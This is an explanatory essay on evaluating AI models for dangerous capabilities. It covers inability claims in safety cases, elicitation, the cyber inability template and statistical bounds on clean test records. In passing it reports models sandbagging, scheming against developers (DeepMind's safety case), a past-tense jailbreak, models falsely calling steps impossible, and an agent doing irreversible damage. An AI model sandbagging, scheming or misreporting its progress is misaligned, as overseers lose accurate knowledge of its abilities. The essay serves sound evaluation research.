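# One positive demonstration against many negative results in testing AI for dangerous capabilities

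## What one success shows and what many failures show

Before releasing a powerful new AI model, developers usually test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity and record whether it completes them. When it completes none, the developer often argues that the model is safe to release because it cannot do serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers largely relied on this argument, openly or tacitly, for the systems of the time.

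A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not find the way to bring it out. A success is much harder to explain away, so a single one can sometimes overturn an argument that rests on several hundred failures.

In this field, a capability is anything that some method of use can get a model to do, even if the model doesn't do it by default. The method includes the wording of the prompt, the software tools the model can operate, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and any further training on the task (fine-tuning). Elicitation is the work of choosing and applying these, and under-elicitation is testing that brings out less than the model can do. In a safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to use "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating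 its models. The reviewers gave the policy half marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, calls a capability claim that leaves out elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test result depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how testers draw their samples, as well as on the model. Changing any of these other factors changes the result, even if the model stays the same.

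An inability claim states that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing under specified conditions. Developers can include such a claim in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer, who cannot meet it just by pointing out that nobody has yet demonstrated the danger.

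Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps of an argument from inability. In slightly simplified form:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which users, or the model acting by itself, could cause the harm.
2. They have designed proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity, such that a model unable to do the tasks is unable to cause the harm.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them.
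4. That training reliably brings out whatever relevant capability the model has.
5. The model will go on lacking the capability for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The testers are good enough, compared with real users and with the model itself, at finding ways to cause the harm.

The test results establish only that the model failed the tasks. The other items on the list are meant to explain why that failure should reassure anyone, and any of them can be wrong. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case may be false or unsupported. For example, "The testers gave the model too little time" would be a defeater for the claim that they searched as well as an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write defeaters into the safety case so that readers can see how it might fail.

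### A running case

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot write code that turns a certain class of software flaws into working attacks. Its staff run three test campaigns of 100 attempts each, and the model never succeeds. The developer puts this claim in its safety case, with the 300 failures as evidence. Then an outside team, using its own tools and a larger budget, reports one success in 1,000 attempts.

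In this invented case, the developer claimed that the model could not do the task, and a single success disproves that claim. Pooling the two records gives one success in 1,300 attempts, which is a low rate but still shows that the model can do the task. The records don't clearly conflict, because the outside team also failed 999 times. A model with the same rare ability could easily produce both the developer's 300 failures and the outside team's one success in 1,000 attempts.

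### Why no number of failures proves "cannot"

A claim that a model cannot do X means that no method of use within the claim's limits gets the model to do X. A single success with such a method therefore makes the claim false. Earlier failures do not change this, because they involved other methods or other runs of the same method.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He argued that laws of nature work like prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine." If scientists accept one observation of something a law forbids, they have refuted the law. But no observation of a single place or object can refute a statement such as "there are white ravens", since the white ravens may be somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl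 Popper* similarly notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that nobody could see one in another. Popper called each kind of statement "unilaterally decidable", because observation can verify a claim that something exists but not refute it, and can refute a prohibition, such as an inability claim, but not verify it.

A developer might object that Popper's reason does not apply to inability claims. Popper was thinking of laws without limits in space and time, and we cannot search the whole world to check those. An inability claim can be limited to a particular model, set of tools and budget, and perhaps a developer could search everything within those limits.

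In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers (numbers up to about 134 million). Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone treating the circuit as a black box could therefore test only a sample, and might miss whole classes of critical cases. This led to his much-quoted remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the sentence, points out that trying every input does prove a program correct when the inputs are few enough.

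Tests of a language model can never be exhaustive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts just 100 fragments long, before anyone varies the tools or the training. Models also normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another run. Dijkstra's solution to the limits of testing was to reason from a program's structure instead of treating it as a black box, which programmers can do if they write the program with that in mind. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can yet use those numbers to prove that the model lacks a capability.

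The writer Gwern applied the point to language models in July 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to its model GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion thread on the site MetaFilter, preserves the remark. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings eventually worked. The logical point doesn't depend on this evidence, which is one user's experience with a very old model and gives no rate that could be applied to a current system.

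Three hundred failures prove nothing about the untried methods, but they can still support the claim, and Kaur argues that this support can be considerable. If a bad behaviour would show up often in a model prone to it, then a clean record over a few hundred trials is strong evidence that the model is not prone to it, and can even outweigh one observed bad output. If the behaviour would be rare even in a model prone to it, the same record is very weak evidence. However, this reasoning only compares a higher rate of harm with a lower one. Kaur holds that a reproduced success settles whether the model can produce the output under any elicitation procedure at all, but that a clean record does not.

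### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The same asymmetry appears when capability is a matter of degree. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so the result sets a lower bound on its capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard this as the firmest result that testing provides, though they add that results on test tasks may carry over only imperfectly to real ones. An upper bound is the most that a model can be argued to be capable of. A failed test does not set one by itself, and in their view current kinds of testing cannot set one at all.

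A developer deciding whether to release a model, or how heavily to guard it, needs to know the upper bound on what a user could get out of it. The lower bound establishes only the minimum set of dangers the developer must protect against. Barnett and Thiergart say that protection must then go further, by an unknown amount. After release, many more people will probe the model than tested it, and some will try things the testers never thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of putting a harmful request into the past tense, which has been enough to get round a model's safety training.

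An experiment close to the running case shows how far a test score can fall below what a model can do. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, had two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, try to exploit known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. Each run was limited to 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ended as soon as the model replied without using a tool, for example to say that it had finished or could get no further. More than nine in ten runs ended this way before reaching the turn limit.

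The researchers then made the models keep working and changed when and how the models summarised their earlier work. With the same limit on turns, MiMo's score on a set of 21 tasks rose from 32.4% to 67.0%. The score measures progress through 16 graded steps towards full control of the program. An evaluator who had kept to the original rule would have reported 32.4%. That figure would have been correct as a lower bound, but as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve it would have been less than half the true figure, which is at least 67.0%.

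In their summaries of the experiment, the models often wrote that some step was impossible. In Kang and colleagues' comparisons, the same run later achieved the "impossible" step in 10.6% of cases for DeepSeek and 13.7% for MiMo. Runs without such a declaration achieved the step about twice as often, though the researchers counted those successes over the whole run and not just a later part of it. The declarations were therefore somewhat informative, but wrong more than one time in ten. The researchers' remedy was to have the model write that it had "not yet found a way to achieve X" instead of "X is impossible". A developer's test report could word its negative results the same way.

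### Two limits on the logic

One success refutes an inability claim only if the success is real. Popper wrote that a few stray reports contradicting a theory will hardly lead scientists to give it up, and that they should do so only when someone finds a reproducible effect. In some cases, he added, an effect can count as reproducible without recurring even once. If someone reports a family of white ravens at the New York zoo and the birds have died by the time a sceptic arrives, the sceptic can still question witnesses and look at documents. The report must include something that other people can check.

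In the running case, a success that came once in 1,000 attempts may not come again for a long while, even if it was genuine. Other people can still test the exploit by running its code against the flawed program, without waiting for the model to write it again. But they would not learn from this whether the model wrote the code unaided or a member of the team supplied the decisive step.

To refute a claim, a success must also be a case that the claim rules out. A white raven in New York does not refute "all the ravens in the Tower of London are black", and a success on a large budget does not refute a claim about what attackers can do on a small one. One success in 1,000 attempts does not refute a claim that the model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts.

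The developer in the running case claimed that its model "cannot exploit" these flaws, without specifying tools or budget. Read literally, the claim covers the outside team's attempts, so a single real success among them makes it false. The developer could reply that it had always meant a smaller budget. Popper recognised that changing a definition after the event can save any theory from any observation. He allowed such changes where they are useful, provided that everyone then examines the altered theory as if it were new. By that standard, a developer that adds a budget limit after the report arrives has made a different claim, and it has yet to argue that this narrower claim is enough to show that the model is safe.

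## Stating what the model is claimed to be unable to do

On the strength of the same 300 failures, the developer in the running case could have made several different claims. The damage done by the outside team's single exploit depends on which claim the developer chose. Four kinds need separate names:

- An any-method claim: no prompting, tools, budget or further training will get the model to write a working exploit for these flaws.
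- A rate claim: the model writes a working exploit in fewer than one attempt in 100.
- An actor claim: a person without security training, with $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, cannot get a working exploit out of the model.
- An uplift claim: the model does not make a person without security training as effective as a junior security professional.

### What one success does to each claim

A claim that no method can get a model to do something is disproved by one genuine success, no matter who achieved it or what resources they used. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example of such a claim, that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The example also cites training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests in tested scenarios. This supports a much weaker claim, since a model that refuses a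 task may still be able to do it.

Developers sometimes have to make claims this strong. If the worry is misuse, testers need only get as much out of the model as malicious users could. But if the model might cause harm on its own initiative, there is no human attacker to set the standard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that testers must then get close to the "true limit" of what the model can do, and that it is unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done so.

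A claim about a model's success rate can be true even if the model succeeds once, and the outside team's record supports the claim above. A model that succeeded once in 100 attempts would average ten successes in 1,000, and the team got one. If the developer had claimed fewer than one success in 10,000 attempts, the same record would be evidence against the claim but wouldn't refute it, because a model with exactly that rate would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

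A low success rate per attempt may not be very reassuring, though. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 700 attempts has about an even chance of getting a working exploit. Software can often check automatically whether an exploit works, so failed attempts use up little except computing time. A developer who claims that the success rate is low therefore also has to argue about how many attempts an attacker could make.

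An actor claim already includes that limit. Goemans and colleagues define seven levels of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Their "technical non-expert", who might be a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The state may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. If the outside team consisted of security specialists with $20,000, their success does not contradict a claim about data analysts with $1,000. It does make the claim less likely to stay true, because the team might publish its tools, or computing might get cheaper, and then a data analyst could do the same.

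Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do. Showing what someone achieved with the model is therefore not enough to refute a claim that it gives no uplift, because the same person might have managed without it. The usual way to test the claim is a randomised trial in which only some participants have the model. The claim can also be false when the model never completes an exploit by itself but supplies the one step that a beginner could not have worked out.

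The word "uplift" can also be used in different senses. Goemans and colleagues use it to mean a rise from one grade of attacker to a higher one. This excludes an expert who uses the model to attack ten times as many targets, because the attacker's grade hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues accept that future work should cover attacks that become larger or more frequent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that "uplift" may have a stricter meaning in claims near the top of a safety case than in the claims that support them. A developer could then test for uplift in one sense and draw a conclusion about uplift in another.

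A single word in a developer's danger threshold can affect whether one successful attack shows that a model has reached it. OpenAI's safety policy gives two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened" real-world systems "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. One exploit for one browser would refute the claim that a model cannot break into well-defended browsers. It would not refute the claim that the model is below the Critical level under the first criterion, because that criterion requires "all" severity levels and "many" systems.

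OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports demonstrations including a complete break-out from a hardened browser and a takeover of a hardened operating system. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on a benchmark of known ones. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, which it had to do to make any claim about "many" systems.

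### The cyber inability template

Astra went on general release two days later, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) OpenAI relied on stronger protections where it might once have argued from inability. Inability claims are still useful, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, predicts in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that arguments from safeguards will usually contain some. The institute developed the template with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Goemans and colleagues set it out in full. The template's main claim is about uplift in cyberattacks, and the developer breaks it down into smaller claims that test results can support.

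The top claim, labelled C1.1, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two subclaims, one about conventional attacks (C2.1) and one about novel attacks (C2.2). The developer supports C2.1 as follows.

1. Risk model. The developer names an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example, C3.1, is that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer has to test at least the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a system incapable of those is very likely incapable of harder ones. A supporting claim, C3.x, is that the developer chose the right risk models.
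2. Proxy tasks. Nobody can test a model on a real power station, so testers use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set of exercises covers finding flaws (C4.1) and another covers exploiting them (C4.2). C5.1 is the claim that these are good stand-ins for the real activity.
3. Threshold. The developer estimates how people of different grades would score on the same exercises, ideally by experiment. C5.2 is the claim that the resulting pass mark separates harmless models from useful accomplices.
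4. Test result. C7.1 is the claim that the model did not score higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.
5. Elicitation. C7.x is the separate claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model. It divides into C8.1, that they tried hard enough, and C8.2, that the model was not sandbagging. The template assumes without evidence that these are the only two ways to under-elicit a model.

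Even this wording has a small gap. A model that exactly equalled the apprentice would satisfy C7.1, although C3.1 rules out raising a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

A positive report can count against any of these claims, depending on what it contains:

| Claim | A report that would count against it |
|---|---|
| C2.2: no risk of novel attacks | The model devises an attack of a kind nobody has seen before |
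| C3.1: no uplift for non-experts | Non-experts with the model perform like apprentices, and similar people without it do not |
| C3.x: the right risk models | The model is no help to non-experts but gives skilled attackers a serious new ability |
| C5.1: good proxy tasks | The model carries out a real attack while still failing the exercises |
| C5.2: a sound threshold | A model that scores below the pass mark gives attackers substantial help |
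| C7.1: the test result | Someone finds a mistake in the original scoring |
| C8.1: enough effort | The model passes the same exercises with tools or attempts that a real attacker could be expected to use |
| C8.2: no sandbagging | The model passes once someone finds a way to stop it holding back |

Suppose the developer in the running case had used this template. C7.1 would still be true after the outside team's exploit, because the 300 failures did happen. The exploit would bear most directly on C8.1. But Goemans and colleagues judge effort against what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do, and the outside team had a larger budget than a non-expert would. The developer could therefore accept the exploit as genuine and still maintain that it had tested hard enough for a non-expert attacker.

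That defence creates a problem for C3.x. The developer tested the easy scenario on the assumption that a model useless to beginners would be useless for anything worse. A model that fails beginners but works for specialists would contradict that assumption. The developer would then need another risk model with a more capable attacker, and 300 attempts may have been far too few for that attacker.

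C2.2 has a different weakness. The developer supports the claim with plans to watch for novel attacks and to take the system offline if one appears. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template attaches this evidence to the claim without an argument to connect them. The objection seems right. Plans for responding to a novel attack are no reason to think the model cannot produce one, and a single novel attack would make the claim false even if every plan worked.

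Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, which they call a limitation. A developer will be surer of some claims than others, so they suggest giving each one a probability. Barrett and colleagues tried this on an expanded fragment of the template, where the conclusion depended on all seven components being true. Assuming the components are independent, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 20 components at 99.3% each, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 87%.

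It is hard to put an honest number on confidence in a claim. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of doing so and one took a positive view. Rough numbers would still be useful when someone reports a positive result that nobody has confirmed. The report might reduce a reviewer's confidence in C8.1 from 95% to 70%, and a format that allows only "true" and "false" can't record that change. The AI Security Institute makes the related point that the closer a model's scores come to the threshold, the less confidence anyone should have in the inability argument, which is one reason to leave a margin of safety.

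### Success on a proxy task

If the outside team's exploit worked against a program set up for testing, the team has shown that the model can do a proxy task. This doesn't show whether the model could help someone attack a real company, because the attacker would also have to find a vulnerable machine, reach it, avoid notice and do damage once inside.

The template relies on proxy tasks that a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous task, but being able to do them is not enough. For example, someone who cannot swim 50 metres cannot swim the English Channel. Once they can swim 50 metres, that argument no longer holds, but there is still little reason to think they can swim the Channel.

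A success on a proxy task can invalidate a safety argument without proving that the model is dangerous. In the method Barrett and colleagues apply, an unanswered doubt about a low-level claim makes every claim above it "unsupported", including the top one. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the developer can no longer rely on it.

How strongly success on a proxy suggests real danger depends on the proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers first check whether a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. It suggests a standard of R² above 0.25 on new data, which a proxy could meet while leaving nearly three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

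*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) says that a developer needs stronger protections as soon as its own testers succeed at a proxy for causing harm, even without proof of real danger.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. In the meantime, OpenAI no longer claimed that Astra was below the Critical level but did not yet claim that Astra had reached it, which is a reasonable intermediate position for any developer whose model has just passed a proxy test.

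### Repairing a badly worded claim

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its developers. The company argued that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Its main claim was that a model X, in a deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", where "misaligned" means having aims its developers did not intend.

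Six outside reviewers, including Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure but found the claim much broader than the argument. The case did not fill in X and Y or define "severe harm". "Internal deployment" could mean one laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The abstract used "almost certainly incapable", while the headline claim used "could not". The argument covered only scheming, but the claim did not include that restriction.

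Wording like this makes it hard to say what a positive demonstration would refute. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The incident involved no stealth, and the reviewers use it to argue that severe harm does not require stealth. Suppose a misaligned Gemini made a similar change openly and a tired engineer approved it. Read literally, DeepMind's claim would be false. DeepMind could reply that it had only meant scheming, or that the harm was not severe, and the wording would not settle the dispute.

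The reviewers recommend either writing the mechanism and scope into the claim or adding arguments to cover the rest. Using their definition of severe harm, a revised claim might begin: "Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the listed tools and under the oversight described, almost certainly cannot cause $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths in a single incident by covertly working against Google DeepMind staff." This claim would still need better evidence. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment.

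In the running case, the developer should similarly replace the claim "The model cannot exploit this class of flaws", perhaps with "Until our next tests in March, a data analyst with no security training, spending up to $1,000 and four weeks and using any publicly available tools, has less than a 1% chance of getting the model to write a working exploit for a flaw of this class."

If the outside team's 1,000 attempts cost $20 each, the data analyst could afford 50. At the team's success rate of one in 1,000, 50 attempts give about a 5% chance of a working exploit, well above the claimed 1%. This does not refute the claim, because a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The claim already includes a budget limit, so the developer cannot answer by adding one. It could still argue that the team relied on private tools or on skills that a data analyst lacks, and the team's records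 should show whether that is true.

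## Calculating what the negative results are worth

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

In the running case, the developer made 300 attempts (n = 300) and all of them failed. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the result would be surprising. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 74%.

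| True success rate | No success in 300 attempts | No success in 1,000 | No success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Kaur calls these figures false-certification probabilities and calculates them for public sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a harm rate of 0.1% about 59% of the time.

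A short test can miss even common behaviour. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed the task properly in the other 27. An auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate of damage, an auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### An upper limit from a clean record

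When every attempt has failed, solving the same formula for p gives an upper limit on the success rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 attempts. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would have been more than 95%.

The upper limit is about 3/n when p is small, because (1 − p)^n is then close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is very close to 0.05. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their example was a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The upper limit for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known rate for the old one, so the absence of reactions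 in 167 patients could not show that the new agent was as safe.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same reminder to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They recommend the shortcut for more than 30 cases. For ten attempts, it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

The rule of three applies only when there are no successes. The Clopper–Pearson method, also called the exact interval, works for any number. With a 5% cut-off at each end, its upper limit is the success rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing so few successes, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing so many. The outside team's one success in 1,000 attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.005% and an upper limit of about 0.47%. With no successes, the lower limit is always zero. *Sound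 Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raising the lower limit above zero can take an enormous number of samples when the true rate is small.

The outside team's 1,000 attempts with one success are better evidence that the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 100 than the developer's 300 attempts with none. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.47% from the team's attempts and 0.99% from the developer's. If the true rate were 1%, the team would have had about one chance in 2,000 of getting one success or fewer. The team's limit applies to its own tools and budget, and it carries over to other methods only if they work no better.

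The 95% in these limits means that a tester who always follows this procedure will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 1%. That claim requires a prior, a statement of how probable each rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the event has not yet been observed. Statisticians use several priors that are meant to be neutral. After 300 failures, one of them puts 95% of the probability on rates below 0.99%, and another puts it on rates below 0.64%.

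Winkler and his co-authors prefer to use existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, their best guess before seeing the new data was that its rate equaled the old agent's, with a 95% chance that it was less than five times as high. After 167 clean cases, their limit was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. This approach is harder to apply to a new AI model. The closest equivalent to the old agent is the previous model, which was probably less capable, and the developer choosing the prior has an interest in the result.

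They also warn against using the upper limit as the best estimate. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. Using the upper limit looked cautious, but it made the disorder seem less likely because it assumed a higher rate of false positives.

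The upper limit on the success rate matters most when use of the model will far exceed testing. At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 later attempts will produce about ten working exploits, and the chance of none is 0.005%. The developer's 300 failures are compatible with a success rate that would produce nearly a hundred exploits in the same number of attempts.

Users will also ask in different ways. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the probability that each query produces a harmful behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, and used this to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method uses information that a plain count misses, since a query with a one-in-50 chance of producing harm and a query with no chance usually give the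 same result when each is tried once.

### Setting the size of a test in advance

A developer can calculate how many attempts it needs to rule out a given success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), treat this as a one-sided statistical test. The developer chooses a threshold rate and concludes that the true rate is lower only if its results would be improbable at the threshold. With a 5% risk of error, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

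The test should also have a good chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the claimed limit. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. A model with a true rate of 0.1% satisfies the claim "below 1%", but it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so failing the test. The developer could instead plan 473 attempts and allow one success. The risk of wrongly clearing a model with a true rate of 1% would still be 5%, but the model at 0.1% would pass 92% of the time. When the claim is about a rate, it may therefore be sensible to decide before testing to allow a success.

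The developer has to choose the rule before seeing the results. If it plans 299 attempts, gets one success and then decides to continue to 473, it gives itself two chances to pass. Its risk of wrongly clearing a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts rises to about 7.6%.

A sequential test lets a developer check results as they come in without this problem. After each attempt, the tester updates the odds that the success rate is the higher of two values, say 1% rather than 0.1%, and stops when the odds cross one of two limits set beforehand. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.991 and each success multiplies them by ten, so one success offsets about 254 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

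They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. A developer that tests ten capabilities, each with a 5% risk of error, could have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% then takes 528 clean attempts per capability instead of 299.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Similarly, Kaur surveyed eight public test sets and found that seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%.

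### When a clean record outweighs one failure

An upper limit shows which rates are still consistent with the test results. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favor one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the results under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the results don't help decide between the two.

Kaur compares a higher harm rate with one half as large, because safety reports often include claims of a halved risk. For a clean record over n tests, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, where p is the higher rate. With the developer's 300 negative results, the ratio for 1% against 0.5% is 0.22, which divides the odds of the higher rate by about 4.5. For 0.1% against 0.05% the ratio is 0.86, which hardly changes the odds, because a clean record is likely at either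 rate.

To cut the odds by half, a test needs about 1.4/p clean attempts, where p is the higher rate. This means 138 attempts when the higher rate is 1%, and 13,862 when it is 0.01%. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean record can halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that, for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their test sets and rely on some other kind of evidence. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption. Cheaper computing would raise it, but a test ten times larger lowers the threshold only tenfold. Nobody has good measurements of the rates, so Kaur does not say that any particular danger falls below the threshold. Halving the odds is also only an example, and how large a shift a developer should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong.

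The same method gives the value of one harmful output among n prompts. At 520 prompts, the two possible results compare as follows:

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | 0 harmful in 520 | 1 harmful in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate, 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 5 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | Favours the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate, 1.7 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.2 to 1 |
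| 1 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. The clean record is stronger evidence than the single failure when the higher rate is above this, and weaker when it is below. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it is about 2.3 in 1,000 for 300 prompts.

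This qualifies the idea that one bad result always counts for more than a clean record, though by less than it first appears to. If the higher rate is above 2.67 in 1,000, one harmful output in 520 is also evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would probably have produced several. The two results support different rates, with the clean record as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000, and even then both are weak evidence.

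The comparison concerns rates only, so one genuine success still refutes a claim that the model never produces the harm. A record of 10,000 failures and no successes all but rules out a success rate of 0.1%, so Kaur's claim that a clean record of any size has almost no bearing on bare ability is too strong for any particular rate. But a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would still have a 99% chance of failing all 10,000, and however long the test, some success rates are too low for it to detect reliably.

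### What counts as one attempt

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but real test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation tends to fail the rest. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

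If the developer's 300 attempts were 12 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ was only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 88. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. This is a rough guide; Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula and recommends a model that lets the success rate vary from group to group.

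The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, which reduced the effective sample size to around 130 and widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

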